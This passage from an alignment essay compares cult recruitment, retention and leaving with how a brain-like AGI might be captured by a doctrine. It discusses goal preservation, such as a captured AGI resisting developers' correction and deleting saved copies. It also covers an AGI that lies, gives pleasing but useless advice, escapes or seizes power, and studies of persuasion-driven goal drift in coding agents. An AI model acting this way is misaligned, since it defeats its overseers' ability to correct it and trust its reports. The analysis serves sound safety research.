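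Barker concluded that people could resist the church's techniques and that the effects could be reversed, and her figures support both conclusions. Many parents at the time heard the opposite, and some paid tens of thousands of dollars to "deprogrammers", who kidnapped adult members and locked them up until they renounced their faith.

The figures are weaker evidence about how much the workshops influenced the people who did join. Defenders of the mind-control idea reply that they never expected it to work on everyone, and that turning 4 per cent of workshop guests into full-time members is impressive. By comparison, about 1 per cent of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings, and they then went home to their families and jobs. But someone who gives up a weekend for a workshop is probably more interested to begin with than someone who spends an evening in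 a stadium. To measure the workshop's effect, a researcher would have to turn away some interested people at random and see how many joined anyway. If only one in a thousand did, the workshop would have made joining a hundred times as likely, whereas if eighty in a thousand did, it would have added very little.

A group with high turnover can also have a strong hold on a few members. On The Spectator's figures, about 40 of every 100 recruits were still full-time members after two years. If all members were equally likely to leave at any time, 16 of the 100 would remain after four years and 6 after six. If instead 30 would never leave, and the other 70 left so quickly that only 10 of them remained after two years, there would still be 40 members after two years, but 31 after four and 30 after six.

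Galanter's later research fits the second pattern better. Of the engaged church members he followed, 95 per cent were still active three years later. With equal chances of leaving, about 25 per cent would have been. The less committed may have left before they got engaged, or membership may have become harder to give up. An overview of "cult careers" from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes how leaving becomes harder as members marry and have children within the group and lose touch with old friends.

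Rates of refusing and leaving in one church may not apply to other groups. Barker (1986) stresses in *Religious Movements* that new religions differ far more than people often recognise. At Jonestown in Guyana, where Jim Jones and more than 900 of his followers died in 1978, gunmen shot several people who tried to escape into the jungle. When a group uses force to stop members leaving, a low rate of leaving doesn't show that they were persuaded to stay.

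### Why people leave

The sociologist Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, Hare Krishna or the Children of God with 45 who were still members. His 1987 book groups the causes of leaving under five headings: isolation from the outside world, couples within the group, how soon the group expects to transform the world, the warmth between members, and the leadership. Members who fall in love with each other, for example, tend to leave, presumably because they now have a loyalty that competes with their loyalty to the group.

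When Wright asked the leavers he interviewed how they felt about their time in the group, 67 per cent chose "wiser for the experience", 9 per cent chose "duped/brainwashed" and 7 per cent chose "angry". He took this as evidence against brainwashing. Dole (1991), in *Book Review - Leaving Cults*, objects that Wright found the leavers through campus advertisements and their acquaintances, and that the groups provided access to the members. The leavers also had little contact with the organisations that talk about mind control, so they were unlikely to use the term. Dole, who is convinced that brainwashing exists, points to statements in the same interviews that suggest heavy pressure, such as a warning that anyone who left would be spiritually dead.

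Former members' accounts also depend on how they left. In her 1986 review, Barker notes that people who left voluntarily condemn their groups much less than those removed by deprogrammers, and that most people's accounts become more selective over time. Wright's interviews are therefore better evidence of the reasons people remember for leaving than of how much the group had influenced them.

David Bromley and Anson Shupe offered a different kind of explanation, which Introvigne calls role theory in *Bitter Winter*, a magazine sympathetic to new religions. On this view, people take on a social role when they join a group and give it up when they leave. This would help explain why many of the former members Galanter studied stayed loyal to the church's beliefs, since a person can give up a role without rejecting the beliefs that came with it. Bromley has also observed that members who expect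 to be changing may see their doubts as a normal stage of growth, which delays leaving.

Disillusion seems to be a particularly common reason for leaving. Among 101 former members of 27 groups in Spain, disillusion with the group or its leader averaged 3.39 out of 5 as a reason, compared with 2.49 for restrictions on daily life and 2.00 for action by family or friends. Answers about family and friends varied widely, with 42 per cent saying they had played no part and 25 per cent giving them the highest possible score. All the respondents regarded their former group as abusive, so they may have been especially likely to mention deceit.

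A leader's misconduct does not always have this effect. *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) describes a young Zimbabwean member who claimed in 1988 to embody the dead son of the church's founder, Sun Myung Moon. Moon at first endorsed the claim. The man then punished members harshly, and one of his beatings put a senior official in hospital. Eventually Moon announced that his son's spirit had returned to the spirit world. Members could accept this explanation without concluding that Moon had been wrong to endorse the man.

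### Needs that work in both directions

Most of the needs that keep people in cults can also draw them out.

| Need or motive | How it can hold a member | How it can help a member leave |
|---|---|---|
| Company and affection | The group gives warmth and can withdraw it | An old friend, a partner or another doubter offers it elsewhere |
| Family | Parents, spouse or children belong to the group | Relatives outside want the member back |
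| Food and rest | Tired people give in more easily | The member gets fed up with poor food and long hours |
| Interest in new things | The first months are exciting | The routine becomes boring |
| The wish to do good | The group promises a better world | The better world never comes, or the leader behaves badly |

Whether the need keeps people in or draws them out depends largely on who can satisfy it. A second article from CREST reports that friends, relatives or a fellow leaver make it easier to go, while fear of humiliation keeps people in. Members born into a group usually have their family inside it, and Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) reports that many of them put off leaving to avoid a break with their parents. Yet Barker found in later research that a large majority of the Unification Church's first cohort of second-generation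 members have left, so even family ties often fail to keep people in.

The evidence that bodily needs lead people to leave comes mainly from interviews. The sociologist James Beckford found that former British members of the Unification Church had often left because of uncomfortable living conditions, exhaustion and constant demands to raise money. After leaving, some slept more than twelve hours a night for several nights. Boredom is less well documented, though CREST describes a honeymoon period that gradually wears off.

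A brain-like AGI without social drives or a body would lack the first three of these needs, which are both a weakness and a protection. It would still have something like the last, because any agent that joins a group to achieve something has a reason to leave if the group doesn't achieve it.

An invented example shows how the loss of protection could matter more than the loss of weakness. Suppose that every year a doctrine captures 10 per cent of the people who are free of it, and half of those it already holds get free. In the long run, the share it holds at any time will be

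0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50) ≈ 17 per cent

Now suppose that a doctrine captures 1 per cent of free AI systems without these needs each year, a tenth of the rate for people, but that only 1 per cent of captured systems get free each year. The long-run share holding the doctrine is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01), or 50 per cent. If all the systems start out free, a smaller share of them than of people will hold the doctrine for about the first twenty years, and a larger share after that. Nobody has measured either rate for AI systems, but a test that measured only how often a doctrine captures them would leave out how often they get free.

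### What an AI system would have instead

An AI system can still learn from results that it can't explain away. If a sect promises to transform the world by a certain date, its members can check whether that happened. Developers could similarly have a system write down dated predictions from any doctrine it accepts, along with what would count as failure, which would make the predictions harder to reinterpret later. This only works for beliefs that predict something fairly soon. It also doesn't correct values, because a system that has come to want the sect to prosper isn't making a prediction that could turn out false.

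Learning from results also requires a memory of earlier doubts. One former cult member described putting each doubt on an imaginary shelf, until one day the shelf got too heavy and collapsed. If an AGI's planner dropped unwelcome thoughts before storing them, its doubts would never accumulate this way.

Developers can also correct a system by training it further. They must first notice the problem, which is hard if the system behaves normally in tests, and want to correct it, which they won't if they hold the doctrine themselves. Even then, correction can fail. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models that had learned false claims from documents mostly kept them through several rounds of debate, although retraining is a stronger method than argument. Barker reports that members whom their parents had kidnapped for deprogramming frequently returned to their movement "more fanatical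 than before" and no longer trusted their parents. An AGI without social drives would not feel betrayed, but a failed correction could still teach it which signs of the doctrine its developers look for.

Restoring an earlier version has no human equivalent. Developers can go back to a saved copy of a system if they know roughly when the doctrine took hold and have a copy from before then. They lose anything useful the system learned after that copy was made, and they still have to deal with anything the captured version left behind, such as the notes through which overworked agents influenced their successors.

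A system restored to an earlier version is as vulnerable as it was the first time. Two-thirds of the leavers Wright studied felt wiser for the experience, but a restored system has no such experience to learn from, and it may accept the same doctrine again if it meets the same material. Developers could tell it what happened, or train it on a record of the episode, though it would have to trust their account. They could also remove the material, but only if they knew what had caused the problem.

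Finally, developers may be able to inspect a system's internals. To build social drives, Byrnes suggests in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* letting an AGI watch many videos of people until it forms its own concepts of human emotions, which programmers would then find and label. Developers might use similar methods to find the concept of a particular doctrine and see how highly the critic scores it. But the label would become unreliable if the concept later changed, and the probes in the implanted-fact experiments worked least well on the most plausible falsehoods. Byrnes also asks whether programmers could inspect an AGI and intervene directly in what it takes pride in, but leaves open how.

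### Why a planner protects its aims

All of these methods except learning from results require the system to let someone else change it, and an agent that plans ahead has a reason to refuse.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes explains this through the effects of desire. Wanting something mainly leads an agent to act to get it. If the agent thinks that getting it would be good, it will also think that wanting it is good, since the wanting helps bring it about. An agent that wants to cure cancer therefore wants to keep wanting this until somebody has cured it. This is called goal preservation.

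Suppose the agent expects to find ten treatments if it keeps its aim, but only one if it becomes devoted to a sect. Its present aim gives it a strong reason to avoid the sect. If the sect captures it, it will judge by its new aim. It may then expect to win a thousand converts if it stays devoted and none if its developers restore its old aim, so it will resist the developers for the same reason it once resisted the sect. Such an agent would want to protect its saved copies from tampering before capture, but would have a motive to delete them afterwards.

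An agent can protect its aims beforehand only as far as it can foresee changes to them. If a doctrine changes those aims through many small steps, the agent may never face a choice between its old aim and a new one. One reader of Byrnes's notes suggested building an AI that predicts where a whole series of changes to itself would lead before it accepts the first. This would help against gradual capture, as long as the doctrine had not already distorted the predictions.

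An agent that wants to preserve its goals has reason to resist changes to those goals, but not corrections to its false beliefs. If it accepts a sect's false cure because it wants to heal people, it has good reason to welcome correction, because the cure doesn't work. It would resist only if it mistook the correction for an attack, which might happen if the sect's doctrine discredits critics. Developers would therefore have a much better chance of helping a system that has false beliefs than one whose values have changed.

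Byrnes thinks people are different because Approval Reward shapes which desires they regard as truly their own, and nothing in it favours keeping old ones. People whose friends admire open-mindedness will generally want to be open-minded and see some changes in their own values as growth. Byrnes's line "I was enculturated, you got indoctrinated, he got brainwashed" illustrates how the judgement depends on who has changed.

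This makes people easier to convert than a goal-preserving agent, but easier to win back. But the effect depends on whom they want to impress. If a cult becomes a member's main audience and admires steadfastness, wanting to impress it gives the member a reason to resist change.

Byrnes thinks an AGI with Approval Reward might change a great deal when it reflected on its own desires, perhaps more than people do, because it would have more ways to modify itself. He expects that an AGI without it would mostly find better ways to pursue the aims it already had. Time to think would therefore be unlikely to help a captured system without Approval Reward very much.

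### Two dilemmas about changing an AGI's values

Designers might want an AGI whose values can improve but can't be corrupted. Byrnes's *Notes* (July 2026) describe two related dilemmas that make this difficult.

The "visceral reaction updating dilemma" is whether to keep correcting the critic's scores with new labels. Continuing runs into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once someone aims at it. Human raters might, for example, label an explanation honest only because it is too sophisticated for them to find the flaw. If the labels stop, the AGI's concepts drift away from its old scores. A system that learned early to dislike deceiving people might later revise its idea of what counts as a person.

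If the AGI's values continue to be updated, whoever controls the labels can change them at any time, whether that is a cult or a developer trying to undo a cult's influence. Ending the updates would prevent both from changing the AGI's values this way.

The "value drift dilemma" is the choice between fixed values, which are brittle and prevent moral growth, and values that can change, which make an AGI's later aims unpredictable. Byrnes gives the example of believing that torture is bad. A fixed rule against torture needs a fixed definition, and a definition written for human bodies might not cover a simulated mind.

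Byrnes finds both options in each dilemma intuitively unacceptable. He describes rejecting one plan because of the first option, then rejecting its replacement because of the second, and repeating the cycle. He now thinks both dilemmas are facts of life that would apply to humanity's future even if AGI were impossible.

He tentatively suggests mostly continuing to update and leaving values open, as people do now. He would reduce the risk by first using the AGI to think and give advice, which would delay some of the changes that new technology brings. This would help only partly, because philosophical reasoning alone could change the AGI's concepts drastically. He would also rely on the AGI to use foresight to protect the values that matter to it. This is a milder form of goal preservation with the same weakness, since a captured AGI would use its foresight to protect the doctrine.

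### Does decency need real company?

Leaving values open raises the question of what keeps them decent over time. Byrnes debates this with himself in the *Notes*, in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist accepts that pride can make people behave well for a while when nobody is watching, but thinks pride eventually needs real experiences of winning approval or getting caught. People tend to start behaving in strange or harmful ways when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. A very powerful AGI might never face a realistic chance of getting caught, so its decency could fade.

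The optimist replies with the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Critics of Lee's government, which detained opponents without trial, might dispute that, and one ruler proves little. The optimist's better argument is that even if people need occasional real contact, that need may depend on an adjustable feature of the brain. Programmers who understood the feature might be able to build an AGI without the need.

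The pessimist doubts this because of the updating dilemma. An imagined friend's disapproval hurts because of reactions the person learned from real people. If those reactions are never updated, their meaning will slowly shift as the person's concepts change. Occasional contact with real people corrects them, so any system that keeps learning may need such contact. The optimist has no answer to this point and sets it aside.

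Byrnes finds some support for the optimist in his own motives. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he is hardly bothered by annoying people with a public disagreement when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he cares more about being honest and correct than he fears other people's reactions. This is one person's introspection, and he has always had other people around him, so it can't show what would happen after years without them.

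Cults complicate the pessimist's argument, because most members have plenty of social contact. But nearly all the approval and disapproval they get comes from people who share the doctrine. Contact can therefore anchor a person's values only if some of it is with people the group hasn't chosen. The same would apply to an AGI that cared about the approval of a few people picked by its programmers. If those people joined a cult, regular contact with them would pull the AGI's values towards the cult's.

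## Whether the analogy overstates or understates the risk for brain-like AGI

A doctrine can do harm through an AGI only if the system encounters it (exposure), accepts it (susceptibility), keeps believing it after the pressure stops or someone tries to correct it (persistence), and does harm because of it. Cult members and AGIs could differ on each of these conditions separately, so the analogy can overstate one part of the risk and understate another.

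The table compares two brain-like AGIs that differ only in their reward functions.

| Part of the risk | No social drives | Human-like social drives |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Depends on who chooses its data. It feels no loneliness that would send it looking for company. | Also depends on its data, but it seeks out people, and some of them may be recruiters. |
| Susceptibility | Affection and shame have no hold on it. Filtered evidence, discredited critics and threats to its resources can still work. | All of these can work, though programmers could limit whose approval counts. |
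| Persistence | High if its values have changed, because it protects whatever goals it has. False beliefs are easier to correct. | Depends on its company. Friends outside can win it back, and friends inside can hold it. |
| Harm | Its motives contain no concern for people, with or without a doctrine. | Sympathy and pride restrain it, unless the doctrine changes whose feelings count. |

Sympathy is a weaker restraint than it looks because the range of beings it covers can change. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries about an AGI's "moral circle", the set of beings whose feelings matter to it. He thinks people have built-in detectors for faces, speech, gait and soft touch, which respond reliably to family members and not at all to bacteria. Whether people care about beings between those extremes depends a great deal on culture and mood. Someone who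 has always treated bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do, and the change can also go the other way. A doctrine could therefore leave an AGI's sympathy intact but stop it from extending to outsiders.

### Why the analogy may exaggerate the risk

Most of the items on Lifton's list depend on guilt, shame and the wish to belong, which a brain-like AGI will lack unless programmers build them in. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes notes that competition could lead developers to leave out social drives even if programmers learned how to build them. An AGI without these drives would value a cult only as a source of data and perhaps of computing power.

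Recruits also tend to know little about the group they are joining. They usually meet one group at a time and hear its history from its own members. An AGI that had read what former members, sociologists and rival groups have written could recognise the small first request and the advance warning about critics. It would also know that many incompatible doctrines offer equally moving conversion stories, so the stories are poor evidence for any of them. A capable reasoner can also allow for a filter on its evidence, as the reader who knew the newsletter editor's rule did.

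This protection works only if the system acquires the knowledge before it meets the doctrine and then applies it, which motivated reasoning may prevent. The recruiter may also be another AI, and an AGI that easily sees through a human preacher might not see through an AI as clever as itself. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with the computer engineer Wei Dai, discusses the worry about AI "superpersuasion".

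Resistance also depends on how the doctrine fits the system's existing values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents wrote software under an instruction that put one value above another, such as efficiency above security. The researchers added code comments arguing that the agents should break the instruction. The agents broke it much more often when it conflicted with values they already held strongly, such as security and privacy, than when it agreed with them. Firm values therefore protected the agents against some kinds of persuasion but made them more open to others. A doctrine would be most likely to succeed if it looked like a purer version of the system's existing values.

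### Why it may understate the risk

Recruiters win people one at a time, and most people refuse. In Barker's London figures, about 4 per cent of workshop guests were full-time members two years later. If 1,000 different people each have an independent 4 per cent chance of capture, about 40 will be captured, and the number will almost always lie between 20 and 60. If a single AGI has the same 4 per cent chance and its owner later makes 1,000 copies of it, the expected number of captured copies is still 40, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. The 960 or so people who were not captured could notice the believers and object, whereas if all the copies are captured, none of them will object.

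Copies made before the system meets a doctrine are safer, because they may see different things afterward. But they have the same weaknesses, so an argument that converts one would probably convert the others. Copying also lets developers try hundreds of doctrines on test copies and correct the original, which nobody can do with a person, though they can only test the doctrines they think of.

Speed makes supervision harder. The AGI that Byrnes imagines might think 100 times as fast as a person. If a supervisor checked on it once a day, it would do about as much thinking between checks as a person does in three months. Byrnes's pessimist worries mainly about whether decency survives without social contact. But contact with other people also exposes an AGI to objections, which it needs whether or not it enjoys company.

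The owner of a brain-like AGI could also choose everything it reads, whereas even children raised in a sect see neighbours, illness and bad harvests that the leader didn't arrange. This worry is more pressing in Byrnes's scenario because he assumes that brain-like AGI will need far less computing power than most people expect, and that several groups will be able to build it within a year or two of the first. If he is right, a wealthy sect might raise its own AGI. A system that had read only scripture would know too little chemistry or finance to be very dangerous, but the sect could teach it accurate science and give it a slanted account of everything else.

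The analogy may understate the risk because cults have limited power. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists and money. The attack killed more than a dozen people, but the group's earlier attempts to spread anthrax seem to have infected nobody, and its limited competence saved many lives. Byrnes expects a sufficiently advanced brain-like AGI to be able to take control from humanity altogether, so a captured one might not have such limits.

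Copying and power make capture more damaging but not more likely. A developer could accept every argument that the analogy exaggerates the risk and still find the remaining risk unacceptable, because the low success rate of human cults doesn't show how much one captured AGI could do. Speed and control over data can also raise the chance of capture. The analogy is therefore more likely to exaggerate the risk from affection and shame than the risk from one-sided evidence or unsupervised thought.

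### Reaching a doctrine alone

A person can reach an extreme doctrine alone, by following an argument. Zell Kravinsky, an American property investor, gave away nearly all of his fortune of about $45 million, and in 2003 he gave a kidney to a stranger. He put the risk of dying from the operation at about one in 4,000, and reasoned that keeping the kidney would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times the stranger's. Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who lived alone in a cabin in Montana, concluded that industrial society had to be destroyed. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people with homemade bombs.

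Neither case involves reasoning alone. Kaczynski had read the French critic of technology Jacques Ellul, and wrote in his journal that his motive was personal revenge. Kravinsky may have been right. If he had always believed that every life counts equally, he changed his conduct for reasons he would earlier have accepted, which isn't value capture. The definition gives no clear answer when someone would have accepted every step of an argument in advance but rejected its conclusion.

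Long arguments deserve some suspicion for a purely arithmetical reason. If each of 20 steps is 95 per cent likely to be sound, and the errors are independent, the whole argument is sound only about 36 per cent of the time:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

With a hundred such steps, the figure is below 1 per cent. People who discuss their ideas will often hear about a bad step early, but a fast system working alone may build on it for a long time. A computer can check each step of a formal proof in mathematics, but ethics has no comparable check. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that ethics may need especially careful work for this reason, and because good ethical reasoning may be partly specific to humans rather than objectively correct.

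Reasoning can also change what an agent's values refer to. Wei Dai describes "ontological crises", in which an agent revises its picture of what exists so thoroughly that its old goals no longer clearly apply. In a 2012 passage that Byrnes quotes in the *Notes*, Dai argues that losing faith in God is at most a mild case, because the self, other people and ordinary matter all remain. Coming to see the world as made only of microscopic particles is a much bigger change. Cult converts mostly keep their everyday concepts, so an AGI that thought hard about physics or philosophy might change more than they do.

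Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that could have this kind of effect. An evolutionary debunking argument holds that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to their truth, so we should trust those beliefs less. Dale and Saad point out that such arguments recommend drastic changes to human values, and propose using them as test cases, since an approach to alignment that can't cope with them is incomplete.

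An AGI with human-like social drives would be an obvious target for debunking arguments, because it could read that engineers had copied its compassion from an evolved circuit. But learning where a feeling comes from doesn't remove it. Parents who accept an evolutionary explanation of their love for their children generally go on loving them. Likewise, the reward function in Byrnes's design would keep rewarding sympathy whatever the AGI concluded about where sympathy came from. Debunking arguments would be more dangerous if the AGI could edit its own reward function.

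Seth Herd describes a more ordinary route in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025). An agent on a long task keeps checking what each step is for. It sorts product reviews to compare products, and it compares products because a user asked. If it then asks why it does what users ask, it reaches goals that its training left vague. It might conclude that it should be helpful, harmless and honest as its creators intended, or that harmlessness comes first and requires forcing people to be safe. Once it has settled on an interpretation, it has a reason to stop its future self from changing it, which Herd compares to a liquid turning solid.

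Herd thinks the outcome is very hard to predict, and as of September 2025 he had found no experiments that directly tested the effects of such reasoning. In one of his own sessions, Claude Opus 4.1, without being prompted, came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals.

Herd writes about language models, whose goals are spread across instructions and trained habits. A brain-like AGI has its goals in the critic's scores, which leaves less to interpret. But Byrnes expects reflection to change an AGI more if it has Approval Reward, so social drives may make it more open to its own arguments as well as to other people's.

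### Language models left to themselves

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents built on six models a lasting memory and a way to message a human operator, but no task, and told them they could do what they wanted. Each model did three runs of ten cycles, starting every cycle with the notes it had left for itself.

In seven of the 18 runs, the agents invented projects, such as an algorithm based on ant behaviour. In four, they ran experiments on their own thinking, and in the other seven they developed philosophical theories about their own nature. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. This is only mildly reassuring, because the runs were short, the prompt encouraged exploration, and the agents could not act on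 the outside world.

Two episodes are more relevant to how an agent might persuade itself. A Gemini agent wrongly predicted what it would do first in its next cycle. It decided that its actual first step, rereading its notes about itself, had been "consistent with my nature", and moved on to predicting broad types of action, which are harder to get wrong. Scientists refine failed predictions, and so do people protecting a doctrine, but the agent did so without pressure from a group. In another run, Claude Opus 4.1 connected its theories to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. After a single sceptical message from the operator, it conceded that it tended to prefer "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and changed course.

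Szeider also gave each agent's history to the other models and asked them to rate their own inner experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). Grok 4 gave itself a 1 after its own runs, but an average of 9.3 after being given the histories of Claude Sonnet 4. A model's self-rating depended heavily on the history it was given. A captured language model's notes could therefore pass on a self-image as well as beliefs.

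Conversation between two copies can drift much further. For its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic analysed 200 conversations between instances of the model. Nearly all quickly moved to the topic of consciousness, and by 30 turns most had gone on to mutual gratitude and cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or stretches of silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way. The same thing happened within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests. In one of these tests, Claude began by describing a criminal network and ended with lines about a "gateless gate".

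*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* as small biases that grow with every reply. If each turn strengthened a theme by a tenth, for example, the theme would nearly double in 7 turns and grow about seventeenfold in 30. Anthropic's conversations fit this explanation. When the instances could end a conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual material appeared. Being unable to stop may have mattered more than any attachment to the ideas.

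Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics. When both speakers were copies of one model, their language became typical of that model, whatever the topic. The same happened in neutral discussions. When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly shifted its partners' style towards its own, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Talking to a copy of itself therefore did little to move a model away from its own habits, even when the two copies argued opposite sides.

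The spiritual ending has become less common in Claude. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found it in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from models of the 4.5 generation onwards. More than half of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why they couldn't end. However, in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found spiritual endings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in models from three other developers. They used a different prompt and had Sonnet 4.5 classify the conversations, which may explain the disagreement.

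Lopez-Sola and colleagues also surveyed models' beliefs before and after such dialogues. Afterwards, the models agreed more with moral relativism and the idea that nature is conscious, and less with mechanistic explanations. They also answered harmful requests safely more often. The spiritual content may not have been responsible, because the spiritual dialogues and the others came largely from different models, and a dialogue about arithmetic also made one model safer.

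These results show that a language model's stated outlook can change without a recruiter or a doctrine. They don't show that the model has acquired new goals, and the change did not make its behaviour worse in these tests. Szeider attributes the behaviour in his study to training on human text. A brain-like AGI would get into a similar loop only if its critic kept favouring the thoughts involved, for instance because each new connection felt like progress in understanding.

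### Ruthlessness without a doctrine

For an AGI without social drives, the main danger may be its original goal rather than capture by a cult. Byrnes assumes that the first brain-like AGI will be a "ruthless sociopath" that pursues something close to its reward function, has no concern for people, and lies and covers its tracks when that helps. If its programmers reward it for a company's profits, it could do terrible things for profit without any cult doctrine, and a cult that captured it would replace one dangerous goal with another.

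Such a system also seems more likely to lead a cult than to join one. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue imagines a superintelligence that wants human admiration the way some people want prestige. It would brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so they could adore it more.

Sympathy alone would not solve the problem. Byrnes thinks an AGI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. In humans, he argues, the pride that comes from Approval Reward counteracts this. An engineer who leaves out social drives to protect an AGI from cults would therefore also leave out the best-understood source of decency, so capture is mainly a worry about AGIs that would otherwise behave well.

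The prediction of ruthlessness is an argument about machines that don't exist yet, and others are less certain of the outcome. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith is more optimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists, that AIs with alien motives might still refuse to seize power. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this with systems smarter than people.

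One reader of the *Notes* suggested making AGIs averse to risk, so that they would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes answered with an invented case in which a company asks its AGI how to stop a rival's dangerous system. The AGI has three options:

- It can rebel, with a 50 per cent chance of getting everything it wants and a 50 per cent chance of disaster.
- It can give honest advice, which prevents the disaster and earns a payment, but only if people follow it.
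- It can give pleasing advice that won't work, collect the payment and accept the disaster later.

However averse to risk the AGI is, honest advice can beat rebellion only if people are more than 50 per cent likely to follow it. Making the AGI care more about the guaranteed payment also makes the pleasing advice more attractive. Risk aversion might discourage a takeover in other situations, but here it doesn't make the AGI honest.

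### Byrnes's truth-seeking nerd

Byrnes has looked for a design that keeps good social motives but doesn't defer to people. He calls his current favourite the "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", though he says he hates the plan and expects it to fail. The AGI could read every book and website but not alter them. It would work out how humanity might survive the arrival of superintelligence, then discuss the options with people. Its pride in honesty would develop by the desire-first route, from a dislike of confusion.

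He prefers this to an AGI that wants to be a helpful assistant. One that sought people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that sought their eventual approval might brainwash them. Even an AGI that took pride in being helpful would probably flatter them, because few people think it's kind to keep arguing with someone who would rather drop the subject.

This temperament would be a good defence against love-bombing and shaming, since an AGI that doesn't mind annoying people has less reason to go along with them. The harm it could do would also be limited while it only gave advice. The defence would be incomplete because Byrnes still wants the AGI to care somewhat about the approval of particular people. It needs somebody to share its ideas with, and he thinks wanting approval encourages respect for fairness as well as flattery.

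Byrnes raises several objections himself. Disagreeable nerds disagree with each other about many things, so the temperament doesn't guarantee the truth. People may ignore correct advice, particularly if it calls for drastic action. If the AGI cares too much about the future, it may escape and act on its own conclusions, and if it cares too little, it may not focus on what matters. He tentatively thinks a workable middle exists, since some people seem to be in it. He also admits that using human social drives to produce honesty looks strangely convoluted as engineering.

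Another objection is that the AGI could reach a doctrine alone. Someone who doesn't mind disapproval is hard to recruit, but also hard to talk out of a mistake. Most people at least pause when their friends become alarmed, but this AGI might treat the alarm as one more view to refute. Pride in being right could make that worse. The AGI therefore needs to be indifferent to being disliked but very sensitive to good objections, and nobody has shown how to train both traits together.

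A second difficulty is that the AGI could mislead the people it advises. Byrnes suggests that it could win their trust by first being right about things they can check, such as forecasts or mathematics. A cult leader might win over an AGI in the same way. If the AGI had made an early mistake in its reasoning about superintelligence, its well-earned reputation would help spread the mistake. Byrnes acknowledges that greater powers of persuasion would be a "double-edged sword".

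His next project may help with both problems. He wants to explain differences in human personality by how strong each person's innate drives are. If that works, programmers might build several AGIs with different temperaments and have them criticise each other's conclusions. They would be better critics than copies of one system, provided they also learned from different data and their reward functions didn't penalise them too heavily for losing an argument.
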